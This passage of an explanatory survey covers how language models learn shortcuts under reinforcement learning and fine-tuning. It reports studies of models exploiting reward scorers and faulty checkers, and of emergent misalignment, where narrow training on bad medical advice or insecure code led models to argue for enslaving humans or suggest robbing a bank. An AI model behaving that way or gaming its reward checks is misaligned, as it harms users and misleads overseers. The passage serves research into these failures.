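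Training on label-informed traces doesn't always make a model worse at using evidence. *JPO* (2026), a paper on predicting criminal judgments, reports that an unconstrained teacher wrote explanations that started from the verdict. Legal experts changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 test cases. The pretrained model changed its prediction in the legally expected direction 43% of the time, compared with 61% after supervised fine-tuning and 83% after the full training method. The fine-tuned model had learned something about which facts matter, but it still failed to make the expected change in 39% of cases.

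### The DataAlchemy experiments

It is hard to tell from real traces which steps a model has learned to carry out and which it only imitates. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built DataAlchemy, an artificial setting in which a program can check every step. Each problem gives a string of letters and two operations to apply in order. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. For APPL with the instructions rotate and then shift, the trace is NCCY and the answer is CCYN.

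The researchers trained small language models from scratch on some pairs of operations and tested them on others. On familiar pairs, the models got the whole trace and answer right every time. After training on three of the four possible pairs, they got the remaining pair right 0.01% of the time, although each operation was familiar. Their intermediate steps were all correct; the final answers were wrong. A model trained only on rotate-then-shift shows what was happening. Given HUSP and told to rotate twice, it correctly wrote UHFC, then shifted instead of rotating and answered HFCU. (Rotating twice restores the original string, so the answer was HUSP.)

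Models trained on rotate-then-shift and tested on shift-then-rotate showed the reverse, giving the right answer every time with the wrong intermediate step. The two operations give the same result in either order, so applying them in the trained order still worked. When the researchers used reversal and shift, where the order matters, both the steps and the answers were wrong every time.

Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings solved none of the problems with two, three, five or six letters. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also lowered accuracy. But adding about 0.015% of examples of an unseen pair let a model learn that pair quickly.

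These failures are partly due to underspecification. If rotate-then-shift is the only pair in training, the rule "follow the instructions" fits the data no better than "always rotate, then shift". With three pairs, a model can still fit the data by learning each pair as a separate routine.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. With high probability,

test risk ≤ training risk + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

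where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. For a pair that never appears in training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2B. No model can have a risk above B, so in that case the theorem rules nothing out. The evidence for the failure is the experiments themselves.

### Objections and later results

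In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that a model with about 600,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) is too small to tell us much about reasoning models. He also argued that the task is computation, not reasoning, because it never requires a model to weigh alternatives or change course. The study also did not compare the models with people, who do worse outside their own field too.

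The current version of the study answers the point about size by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and two pretrained models fine-tuned on the letter problems. Both pretrained models scored 100% on familiar pairs, but on an unseen pair LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. Goedecke's objection to the task still stands. The fine-tuning was also very heavy, at 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples counting repeats. The results show how rigid a pretrained model can become when it imitates a narrow pattern for long enough, but a few hundred medical cases may not have the same effect.

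Other experiments suggest that the training method matters. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models on chains of three functions and tested them on unseen combinations. Models with only supervised training quickly lost accuracy as the chains got longer, while models that also had reinforcement learning afterwards were on average 40.3% more accurate. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to make a target number. After reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of those with five and about 40% of those with six, with 32 attempts at each. DataAlchemy's models scored zero on a similar change in length.

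*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills well once supervised training had taught the basic ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained this way fully solved 60–70% of problems that combined familiar skills in new ways, but almost none that needed a different kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found only weak transfer to tasks that required an unfamiliar operation.

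DataAlchemy shows that a model can learn to write correct steps without learning to derive the answer from them, and that a test on familiar problems won't reveal the problem. This doesn't mean that reasoning models in general can only replay their training. Quanta Magazine notes that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and the researchers it interviewed accepted that failures in smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones.

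### What eight problems can teach

If a model must already have the basic skills, its prior knowledge should matter more than the number of training examples. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning transferred reasoning to a new context only if pretraining had included some of that context, though about 1% was enough.

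Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on maths problems, science problems and graph puzzles. The training sets ranged from 8 to 2,048 problems, with lower maximums for the puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. They treat Qwen as an example of stronger preparation and Llama as an example of weaker preparation. Qwen2.5-Math, for instance, had an extra trillion tokens of mathematical pretraining.

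A training run saturates when its reward stops rising. Rahman and colleagues define the saturation step as the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. Each run had 496 updates, and they left out the last 50 when searching for this step. The table shows gains from the start of training to saturation, in percentage points, for training on eight problems. The same-subject tests are MATH-500 for maths, SCP-Hard for science and a puzzle called Quantum Lock for graphs. The other-subject test is SCP-Hard for the models trained on maths and MATH-500 for the rest.

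| Training subject | Model | Saturation step | Gain, same subject | Gain, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Maths | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 | 25.3 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 | 32.3 |
| Science | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
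| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Graph puzzles | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 | 9.1 |

(The study's appendix gives different figures for a few of these gains, such as 42.6 instead of 32.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B in maths, but the contrast between the families remains.)

In maths and science, the Llama model saturated early and gained less than Qwen. Qwen's performance in the training subject was nearly the same with eight problems as with 2,048, while Llama needed at least 512 to generalise meaningfully. Results on the graph puzzles were mixed. Llama gained slightly more than Qwen on Quantum Lock, but only 1.8 points on a second puzzle, where Qwen gained 19.8.

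Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on a maths test after training on eight graph puzzles. Eight puzzles cannot teach that much mathematics, so training must have drawn on abilities the model already had. The Llama models had already had instruction training, while the general-purpose Qwen models had not. Some of the difference between the families may therefore come from Qwen learning to present its answers as the test required.

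Rahman and colleagues interpret fast saturation as memorising. Their best evidence comes from runs in which they replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. In maths, Llama's training reward rose almost identically however many labels were wrong, so the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Its test results got worse once half the labels were wrong. Qwen kept its gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong.

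The researchers also tried rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts, which needs no labels. Most models eventually got worse. One Qwen model ended up answering 0 to unrelated science questions, in one case after correctly working out 68.4 grams in its trace.

To find out what separated the models before this training, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 judge whether each trace supported its answer. They call this property faithfulness, but it doesn't establish whether the written argument caused the answer, which needs other tests. In maths, traces supported Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's. Llama's answers were more varied, so a lack of variety does not explain its early saturation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that faithfulness predicts which models will generalise. The evidence is weaker outside maths. In science, nearly all the models'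 traces supported their answers, and only the variety among those supported answers separated the better models from the worse. Each measurement also used only eight problems.

They then tried to improve the weaker model family. Starting from Llama3.2-3B without its instruction training, they fine-tuned one version on full reasoning traces for 43,500 maths problems and another on only the written solutions to the same problems. They also made versions of each that first had extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of maths text. Finally, they trained all the versions with reinforcement learning.

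When that last stage used only eight problems, models trained on traces improved on new problems, while those trained on solutions did not, even after the extra pretraining. Combining traces with the extra pretraining worked best, including when 70% of the labels were wrong and when rewards were based on majority vote. Traces without the extra pretraining brought modest gains with eight problems and no meaningful gain with the wrong labels. Training on traces also made the models' later reasoning support their answers more often.

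This result is a good reason to keep the traces as well as the finished solutions. It does not prove that the logic of the traces was what helped, because nobody tested shuffled traces and the trace data contained almost four times as many tokens. It also comes from one small model in one subject, and few specialised fields have 43,500 worked examples.

A small training set does not by itself produce shortcuts, and how well a model learns from one depends heavily on what it already knows about the subject. A flight school with a few hundred fault reports should therefore check how much its base model knows about piston engines before training it. That knowledge may not be enough to prevent shortcuts, though. Rahman and colleagues planted no misleading cue in their problems, so their results do not show that a well-prepared model would ignore one. Knowing engines well should make the temperature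 readings easier for a model to use, but a workshop code that matches the fault in every training report would also be easy to use.

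## How rewarding only the final answer can teach shortcuts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not train a model to imitate traces, so the model cannot pick up habits from a teacher that already had the answer. But the reward depends only on the final answer, which the model can get right in many ways, including by reading the "portable" mark.

### One update, step by step

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It treats all the model's attempts at one question as a group. From their rewards, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it calculates each attempt's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

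advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the pneumonia model makes four attempts at a patient who has pneumonia and whose X-ray carries the mark.

| Attempt | How it gets there | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the cloudy area in the lung | Pneumonia | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Guesses from the "portable" mark | Pneumonia | 1 | +1 |
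| 3 | Finds the cloudy area but takes it for an old scar | No pneumonia | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Overlooks the cloudy area | No pneumonia | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each word in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training therefore makes every word in attempts 1 and 2 more probable and every word in attempts 3 and 4 less probable. The lucky guess receives the same reward as the careful reading, and the third attempt's correct description of the lung becomes less probable along with its wrong conclusion.

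Two mechanisms keep the update small, but neither takes account of how an attempt reached its answer. The first limits how much each word can affect the update. Let ρ be a word's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The word contributes the smaller of ρ × advantage and ρ′ × advantage to the training objective, where ρ′ is ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a word in a successful attempt stops affecting the update once it is 20% more probable than before. The second mechanism is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which the original version subtracts but some later recipes drop.

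A right answer gets more credit when fewer of the other attempts are right. If only one attempt in four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If an X-ray is so faint that three attempts study the lungs and miss the pneumonia, a fourth that guesses correctly from the mark would get the +1.73. If all four attempts are right, every advantage is zero, so once the model can reliably answer a case from the mark, that case teaches it nothing more about lungs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect reward checks, note that groups with identical rewards are common.

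### Luck averages out, but a useful cue does not

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes giving every word the same credit as a fundamental failure of the algorithm. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that it is less crude when averaged over many attempts. Let p be the model's chance of ending with a right answer, given what it has written so far. Suppose p starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 when the model notes the cloudy area, and reaches 1 when it gives the right answer. The two rises, 0.4 and 0.1, add up to 0.5, which is the reward minus the starting chance. The changes in p add up this way in any attempt, because the values in between cancel out.

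Pang and Wang prove that, with large groups, the average GRPO update credits each word in proportion to how much it raised p. A word that appeared in a successful attempt without raising p gains nothing on average. In practice, groups are small, often 8 or 16 attempts, so any single update is noisy.

Averaging does not remove shortcuts, because p is the chance of a right answer on the training cases. If the mark usually matches the diagnosis in those cases, noting the mark also raises p.

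At hospital A, the mark is right in about 62% of the cases where it and the lung reading disagree. Suppose that two of the four attempts at each patient follow the mark and two follow the lungs. The advantages are zero when the two rules agree, so updates come only from the cases where they disagree, and about 62% of those updates favour the mark. In this simplified picture, thousands of updates would push the model towards using only the mark.

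A cue shared by many cases is more dangerous than one found in a single case, because a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications with a faulty checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers held an average of 12.8% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%, because the checker penalised that answer on the other 63 problems. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the average ended at 16.0%.

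The ten runs behind that last figure ranged from 2% to 56%, and whether training raised or lowered the share depended on the size of the updates. The difference between shared and unshared wrong answers was more consistent, and it disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. The checker was wrong in this experiment, whereas a guess based on the "portable" mark is often right. But like a shared wrong answer, use of the mark is reinforced by many cases at once, here many patients.

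### Splitting the reward into two parts

Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, express the problem as an equation. Face anti-spoofing means deciding whether a camera is looking at a live face or at a photograph, a screen or a mask. A program can check the verdict but not the reasoning. A trace is grounded if it reaches the right verdict from evidence that is really in the image. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

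expected reward = P(right verdict with a grounded trace) + P(right verdict with an ungrounded trace)

Yu and Yu call the second term the shortcut part, though it also includes guesses. At hospital A, a model that reads the lungs scores 0.92 + 0, and a model that follows the mark scores 0 + 0.95. Answer-only training uses only the totals, so it favors the model that follows the mark.

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) gives a theorem for the extreme case, in which the real evidence adds no information about the reward once the shortcut is known. If the shortcut is also much easier to learn, answer-only training has a solution that relies on the shortcut alone. The theorem does not prove that training will reach that solution.

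The data can matter more than the choice of training method. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models on questions about what one character in a story thinks another character believes. On a dataset that contained shortcuts, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 95.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 96.1% after reinforcement learning without a reasoning trace and 94.3% after reinforcement learning with one. On datasets without shortcuts, reinforcement learning with a reasoning trace consistently did best, scoring 89.1% on one of them, compared with 83.1% for supervised fine-tuning. If a model does equally well without a reasoning trace, the questions may not require the reasoning they are supposed to test.

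### Planted cues in a model that uses tools

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding a model only for correct final answers would make it rely on planted cues. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical, and let it search the web or run Python code. In each run, they added one cue, such as a line giving "WEB_INDEX_742" as the source, to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cue therefore marked the kind of question where searching helps, but did not indicate whether a search was necessary.

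The researchers then added the cue to maths problems and measured the change in the model's behaviour:

effect of the cue = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the web-index line raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points, from 0.9% to 40.1%. A "reference" tag raised it by 20.1 points, and an instruction to put the answer between tags raised it by 9.5. On harder problems from the same source as the training problems, the web-index line raised the rate by 19.9 points, the "reference" tag by 7.7 and the instruction by 21.7. The same cues changed the search rate by less than 2 points in models trained without them.

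Final-answer accuracy can miss this kind of shortcut. The model trained with the web-index line got 83.0% of the GSM8K problems right when the line was present and 84.4% when it was absent, a small difference given how many needless searches it made. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. A medical model with the same fault might order an unnecessary scan and still give the right diagnosis.

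In the reverse experiment, the maths problems carried programming cues, such as the header of a code notebook. These cues did not clearly increase Python use on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think the model had not learned to use Python well, so it had no habit for the cues to trigger. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

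The meaning of the cue mattered too. When the researchers moved the programming cues to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

If competence makes these shortcuts possible, a model could become more vulnerable to them as it improves. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one base model with one run per condition, and the model learned only one of the two tools well. A fair test would need a model that had learned both tools well.

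The cue also had to be fairly reliable. Yang and colleagues varied what share of the training questions with the tag instruction were factual. The effect on the harder maths problems was 21.7 points when all of these questions were factual, 11.7 points at 80% and zero at 70%. The "portable" mark, at 95%, would be well above that threshold, but nobody knows whether the threshold is similar for other cues and models.

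A reward for individual decisions removed the effect. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5 points. The cues then changed the search rate by no more than 0.3 points, with little or no loss of accuracy on maths. Yang and colleagues report accuracy under this penalty only for maths problems, where the ideal number of searches is zero, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good.

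### Rewarding the steps

The penalty for needless tool calls is a simple process reward, meaning a reward for the steps as well as the final answer. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, described a more general version in which a separate model scores every step and the algorithm normalises the scores across the group. A word's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, their words get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Training then makes the middle step less likely, even if the final answer is right.

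For a model that reads images, the scorer needs to look at the image too. Yu and Yu used a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model as a judge and gave it the correct label. It scored each trace on whether the evidence was visible in the image, whether the verdict followed from that evidence and whether the trace used specialist knowledge correctly. The judge's score made up 40% of the reward, the verdict 50% and the format 10%. The table gives the average of the error rates on real and fake faces, where guessing would give about 0.5. The first dataset is the one used in training.

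| Training | CelebA-Spoof | LCC-FASD | MSU-MFSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.033 | 0.288 | 0.431 |
| Then reinforcement learning, no judge | 0.033 | 0.270 | 0.429 |
| Then reinforcement learning, with judge | 0.035 | 0.273 | 0.409 |

Rewarding only the verdict and format did not hurt the model's performance on either outside dataset, and on LCC-FASD it did slightly better than the version trained with the judge. The experiment therefore gives no sign that answer-only rewards taught this model a shortcut. The judge helped only a little on MSU-MFSD, where the error ranged from 0.404 to 0.427 over three random seeds. In a run that gave the judge more weight, the error there reached 0.435, worse than with supervised fine-tuning alone. Yu and Yu also seem to have chosen their settings by the results on these same outside datasets, which would make the best run look better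 than it is.

More fundamentally, an image judge can reward a model that uses the shortcut. If a model at hospital A bases its answer on the mark and then describes a cloudy area, the image will usually show one, so the judge would give the description a good score.

A model can also learn to exploit the scorer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, 43% of the reward gained from a process scorer vanished when the researchers rephrased the model's responses, which means that much of the gain had come from wording. In another, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% after it was trained on a process scorer's ratings. Using the scorer only when every attempt at a question had failed prevented that drop.

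A stricter automatic check can sometimes prevent shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which models were meant to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule produced. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule. A checker that closed this loophole kept the measured score close to the true one. It is harder to think of an equivalent check for an X-ray.

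### Scores that rise with random rewards

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test score even when the rewards are random. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A model cannot learn which attempts are good from random rewards, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do.

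Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that training with spurious rewards brought out memorised answers. There is good evidence that the model's earlier training data included the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. Yan and colleagues found that during training with deliberately wrong rewards, the model became better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. This did not happen on LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaked questions.

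They also trained a detector to recognise signs of memorised answers inside the model, and tried to block recall by weakening a small set of the model's artificial neurons whenever the detector fired. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had answered correctly only after the training, 19 became wrong again. The detector never fired on LiveMathBench or the 2025 AIME exam. Recall clearly contributed to some of the new right answers, but the other 109 stayed correct, either because the intervention was too weak or because those answers had another source.

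The effect is strongest in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, using only 38 questions, and a weaker one in Qwen3-8B. They found no such effect in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise reports that random and wrong rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

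Memory may not be the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open and describe two other possible explanations. One is that GRPO's limit on ρ, which affects probable and improbable words differently, strengthens habits the model already has, such as working problems out in code. The other is that stronger models benefit from such training in general, since some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are, and its researchers believe that their training data did not overlap with Qwen's. Even on LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues saw a small improvement, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were right, wrong or random. They suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions better.

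Yan and colleagues call the retrieval a memorisation shortcut. Unlike reliance on the "portable" mark, it needs no incidental cue, because the question itself was in the model's training data. This contamination weakens some of the evidence about small training sets. Rahman and colleagues used MATH-500 to measure the benefit of training on eight maths problems, and some of their models were Qwen2.5-Math models, so some of that benefit may have come from memorisation. Gupta and Joshi give the same warning about every result that uses Qwen2.5-Math with MATH-500 or AIME 2024.

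They recommend training a comparison model with random rewards and testing on questions written after the base model's training data ends. A hospital could train a second copy of its pneumonia model with random rewards. If that copy improved almost as much as the first on the held-out patients, the correct diagnoses would have contributed little to the first model's improvement.

### When sound reasoning gives way to guessing

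Answer-only rewards can also produce a model that reasons properly on familiar cases but stops doing so on harder ones. Pang and Wang found this with puzzles about strings of digits. Each puzzle gives a function's code and an output, and the model must find several inputs that produce that output. One function returns the difference between each digit and the next, comparing the last digit with the first. The inputs 20, 31 and 42 all produce the output 22.

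The two main ways to solve such a puzzle are derivation, which works backwards from the output and makes a free choice only where the function allows one, and enumeration, which guesses whole strings and checks them one by one. Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions. The outputs had four to six digits, and the model had to give two solutions. Almost all of the reward came from running the function on the model's answers, and the rest from format. Another language model then labelled each trace as derivation or enumeration, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 traces.

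On six new functions of the same kind, the model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its answers. It still scored above 80% when the puzzles required three to six solutions. The model used derivation in fewer than half of its answers on each of the other three tests, which used longer outputs, longer outputs with more solutions, and functions that change the length of the string. Its accuracy on the last of these was 6%. In most of the failures, it kept guessing until it ran out of space.

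This is not a shortcut, because the model got its training answers right by using the intended method rather than by following a cue that happened to accompany them. That method would still have worked on the harder puzzles. Enumeration is also a valid method, but it is far too slow for long strings. A test that removed suspicious cues would not reveal the problem. A flight school could have the same problem with a model that works through the engine readings when there is one fault but guesses at parts when there are two. The school would have to test the model on cases with two faults to find out.

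Pang and Wang improved the model by adding an equal number of puzzles with exactly one solution. When only one of 100,000 five-digit strings is right, a guess almost never earns a reward, so derivation gains a clearer advantage. On the functions that change the length of the string, the share of answers using derivation rose from 48% to 91.6%, and accuracy rose from 6% to 25.2%. These gains came even though the tests all asked for several solutions and the new puzzles were not clearly harder. Accuracy on the familiar kind of puzzle hardly changed, so testing only on those puzzles would not have shown the improvement. Two repeat runs gave similar results.

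Simply adding more functions with several solutions did not increase derivation. Two other changes that made guessing less practical also increased it: a shorter limit on the trace and extra restrictions on the digits.

The model could choose the right method and still get the wrong answer, as the 25.2% shows. With three one-solution puzzles for every original puzzle, it used derivation even more often than with equal numbers, but was less accurate. It made more arithmetic mistakes and had had less practice at finding several solutions.

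The collapse may also depend on how well the puzzles match the model's ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the familiar kind of puzzle after training, too low to attribute its failures to a change of method. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 updates, which left little for the training to change. Pang and Wang therefore did their main analysis on a single base model, chosen because the puzzles were at the limit of its ability.

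## When narrow training changes behaviour outside its domain

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model answers questions on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. When asked about subjects other than code, the models sometimes argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In most of these experiments, another language model classifies answers as misaligned if they are harmful, deceptive or malicious.

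A change in behaviour outside the training domain is a different failure from a shortcut, which makes a model wrong within that domain, for example about pneumonia or engine faults. Held-out X-rays or fault reports would not reveal such a change, because they contain no questions on other subjects.

### Experiments with bad medical advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They did the same for seven other subjects, including car maintenance, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. Then they asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

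Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. The correct sets used the same questions, so the wrong answers caused the change, not the subject. A copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice, asked for quick ways to make money, began its list with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. (About ten of the 44 questions concerned health, so the test was not entirely out of domain for the copy trained on health advice.)

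In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 7,000 pieces of bad medical advice, and others on finance and extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, training on such data could make a 14-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers 40% of the time. The model had not simply broken down, since 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

Medical data seem especially likely to misalign models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 open models they tried, while training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two. With code, they could usually stop training after the model had learned most of the task but before it became misaligned. But misalignment from medical advice appeared when the model had learned only 39% of the task on average.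 They point out that their test questions about safety and harm overlap with medical advice, which probably explains some of the difference.

There is less evidence about reasoning models. In *Thought Crime*, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on harmful medical, legal and security data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite the resulting misalignment rate as about 42% for Qwen3-32B after medical training, and 0–9% for Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another that rewarded accurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers caused misalignment in many of the subject areas tested, and caused more in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Some reasoning traces mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

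Some newer models resist the effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the training domain. For each behaviour they calculated:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Models trained on correct answers to the same prompts had shifts near zero. The Qwen result may partly reflect the fine-tuning method, which left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between the shift and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models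 were more susceptible.

### Why the change might spread

A model could fit a set of bad medical answers equally well by learning "give bad advice when the question is medical" or simply "give bad advice". This is another case of underspecification, because no training example shows a good answer to a non-medical question, such as one about money.

The proposed explanation is that the general rule is easier to learn than the narrow one. Pretraining text contains many characters, some of them malicious, and training can fit the data by strengthening the model's tendency to imitate one of them. The narrow rule requires the same change plus a condition that limits it to medicine. This resembles models' preference for easy cues.

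In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to misbehave only in the domain it was trained on. According to Epifano's summary in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), it can, but only if training penalises departures from the original model's outputs. The general solution, misbehaving in other domains too, was more stable and more efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no strong run that stayed better aligned while fitting the training data equally well.

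Changing a model's internal activations directly gives better evidence that characters are involved. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four open models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified such patterns before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that the training uses something already in the model.

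Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment weakened as questions became less similar to the training data, as measured by the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance from the training data and maliciousness averaged −0.73. They argue against the view that the model changes character altogether, because such a model should be about as malicious on one subject as on another. Putting the same content into code instead of advice also roughly halved the misalignment rate.

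Researchers also removed the activation pattern associated with misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own pattern lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the pattern found in a code-trained model raised it to 15.3%. These opposite effects are inconsistent with a single "evil" pattern shared by all such models.

Their comparison with models instructed to act evil is less convincing. Those models showed no consistent relationship with distance, but the instruction was present in every conversation, whereas fine-tuning could tie a character to particular kinds of question. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but 8.7% of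 its answers were misaligned when a question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

The evidence therefore fits better with the idea that training strengthens a tendency already in the model, most of all for questions resembling the training data, than with the idea of a single evil character that appears everywhere. Even this explanation may be too simple, since Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that the effect is highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset.

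### How much flawed data it takes

Most developers are not training on thousands of deliberately harmful answers. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice in sets of 6,000, and mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also used 6,000 examples and GPT-4o, but saw a noticeable effect in health only when more than 75% were wrong. (Their conclusion warns of a dramatic drop in safety at 10%, which contradicts their own results section.)

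The effect of narrow training depends on more than the share of bad answers. Epifano trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,849 of Turner's bad medical answers and an equal number of harmless chat examples, then either deleted some of the bad answers or replaced them with correct ones.

| Change to the bad answers | Bad answers as a share of all data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
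| A quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

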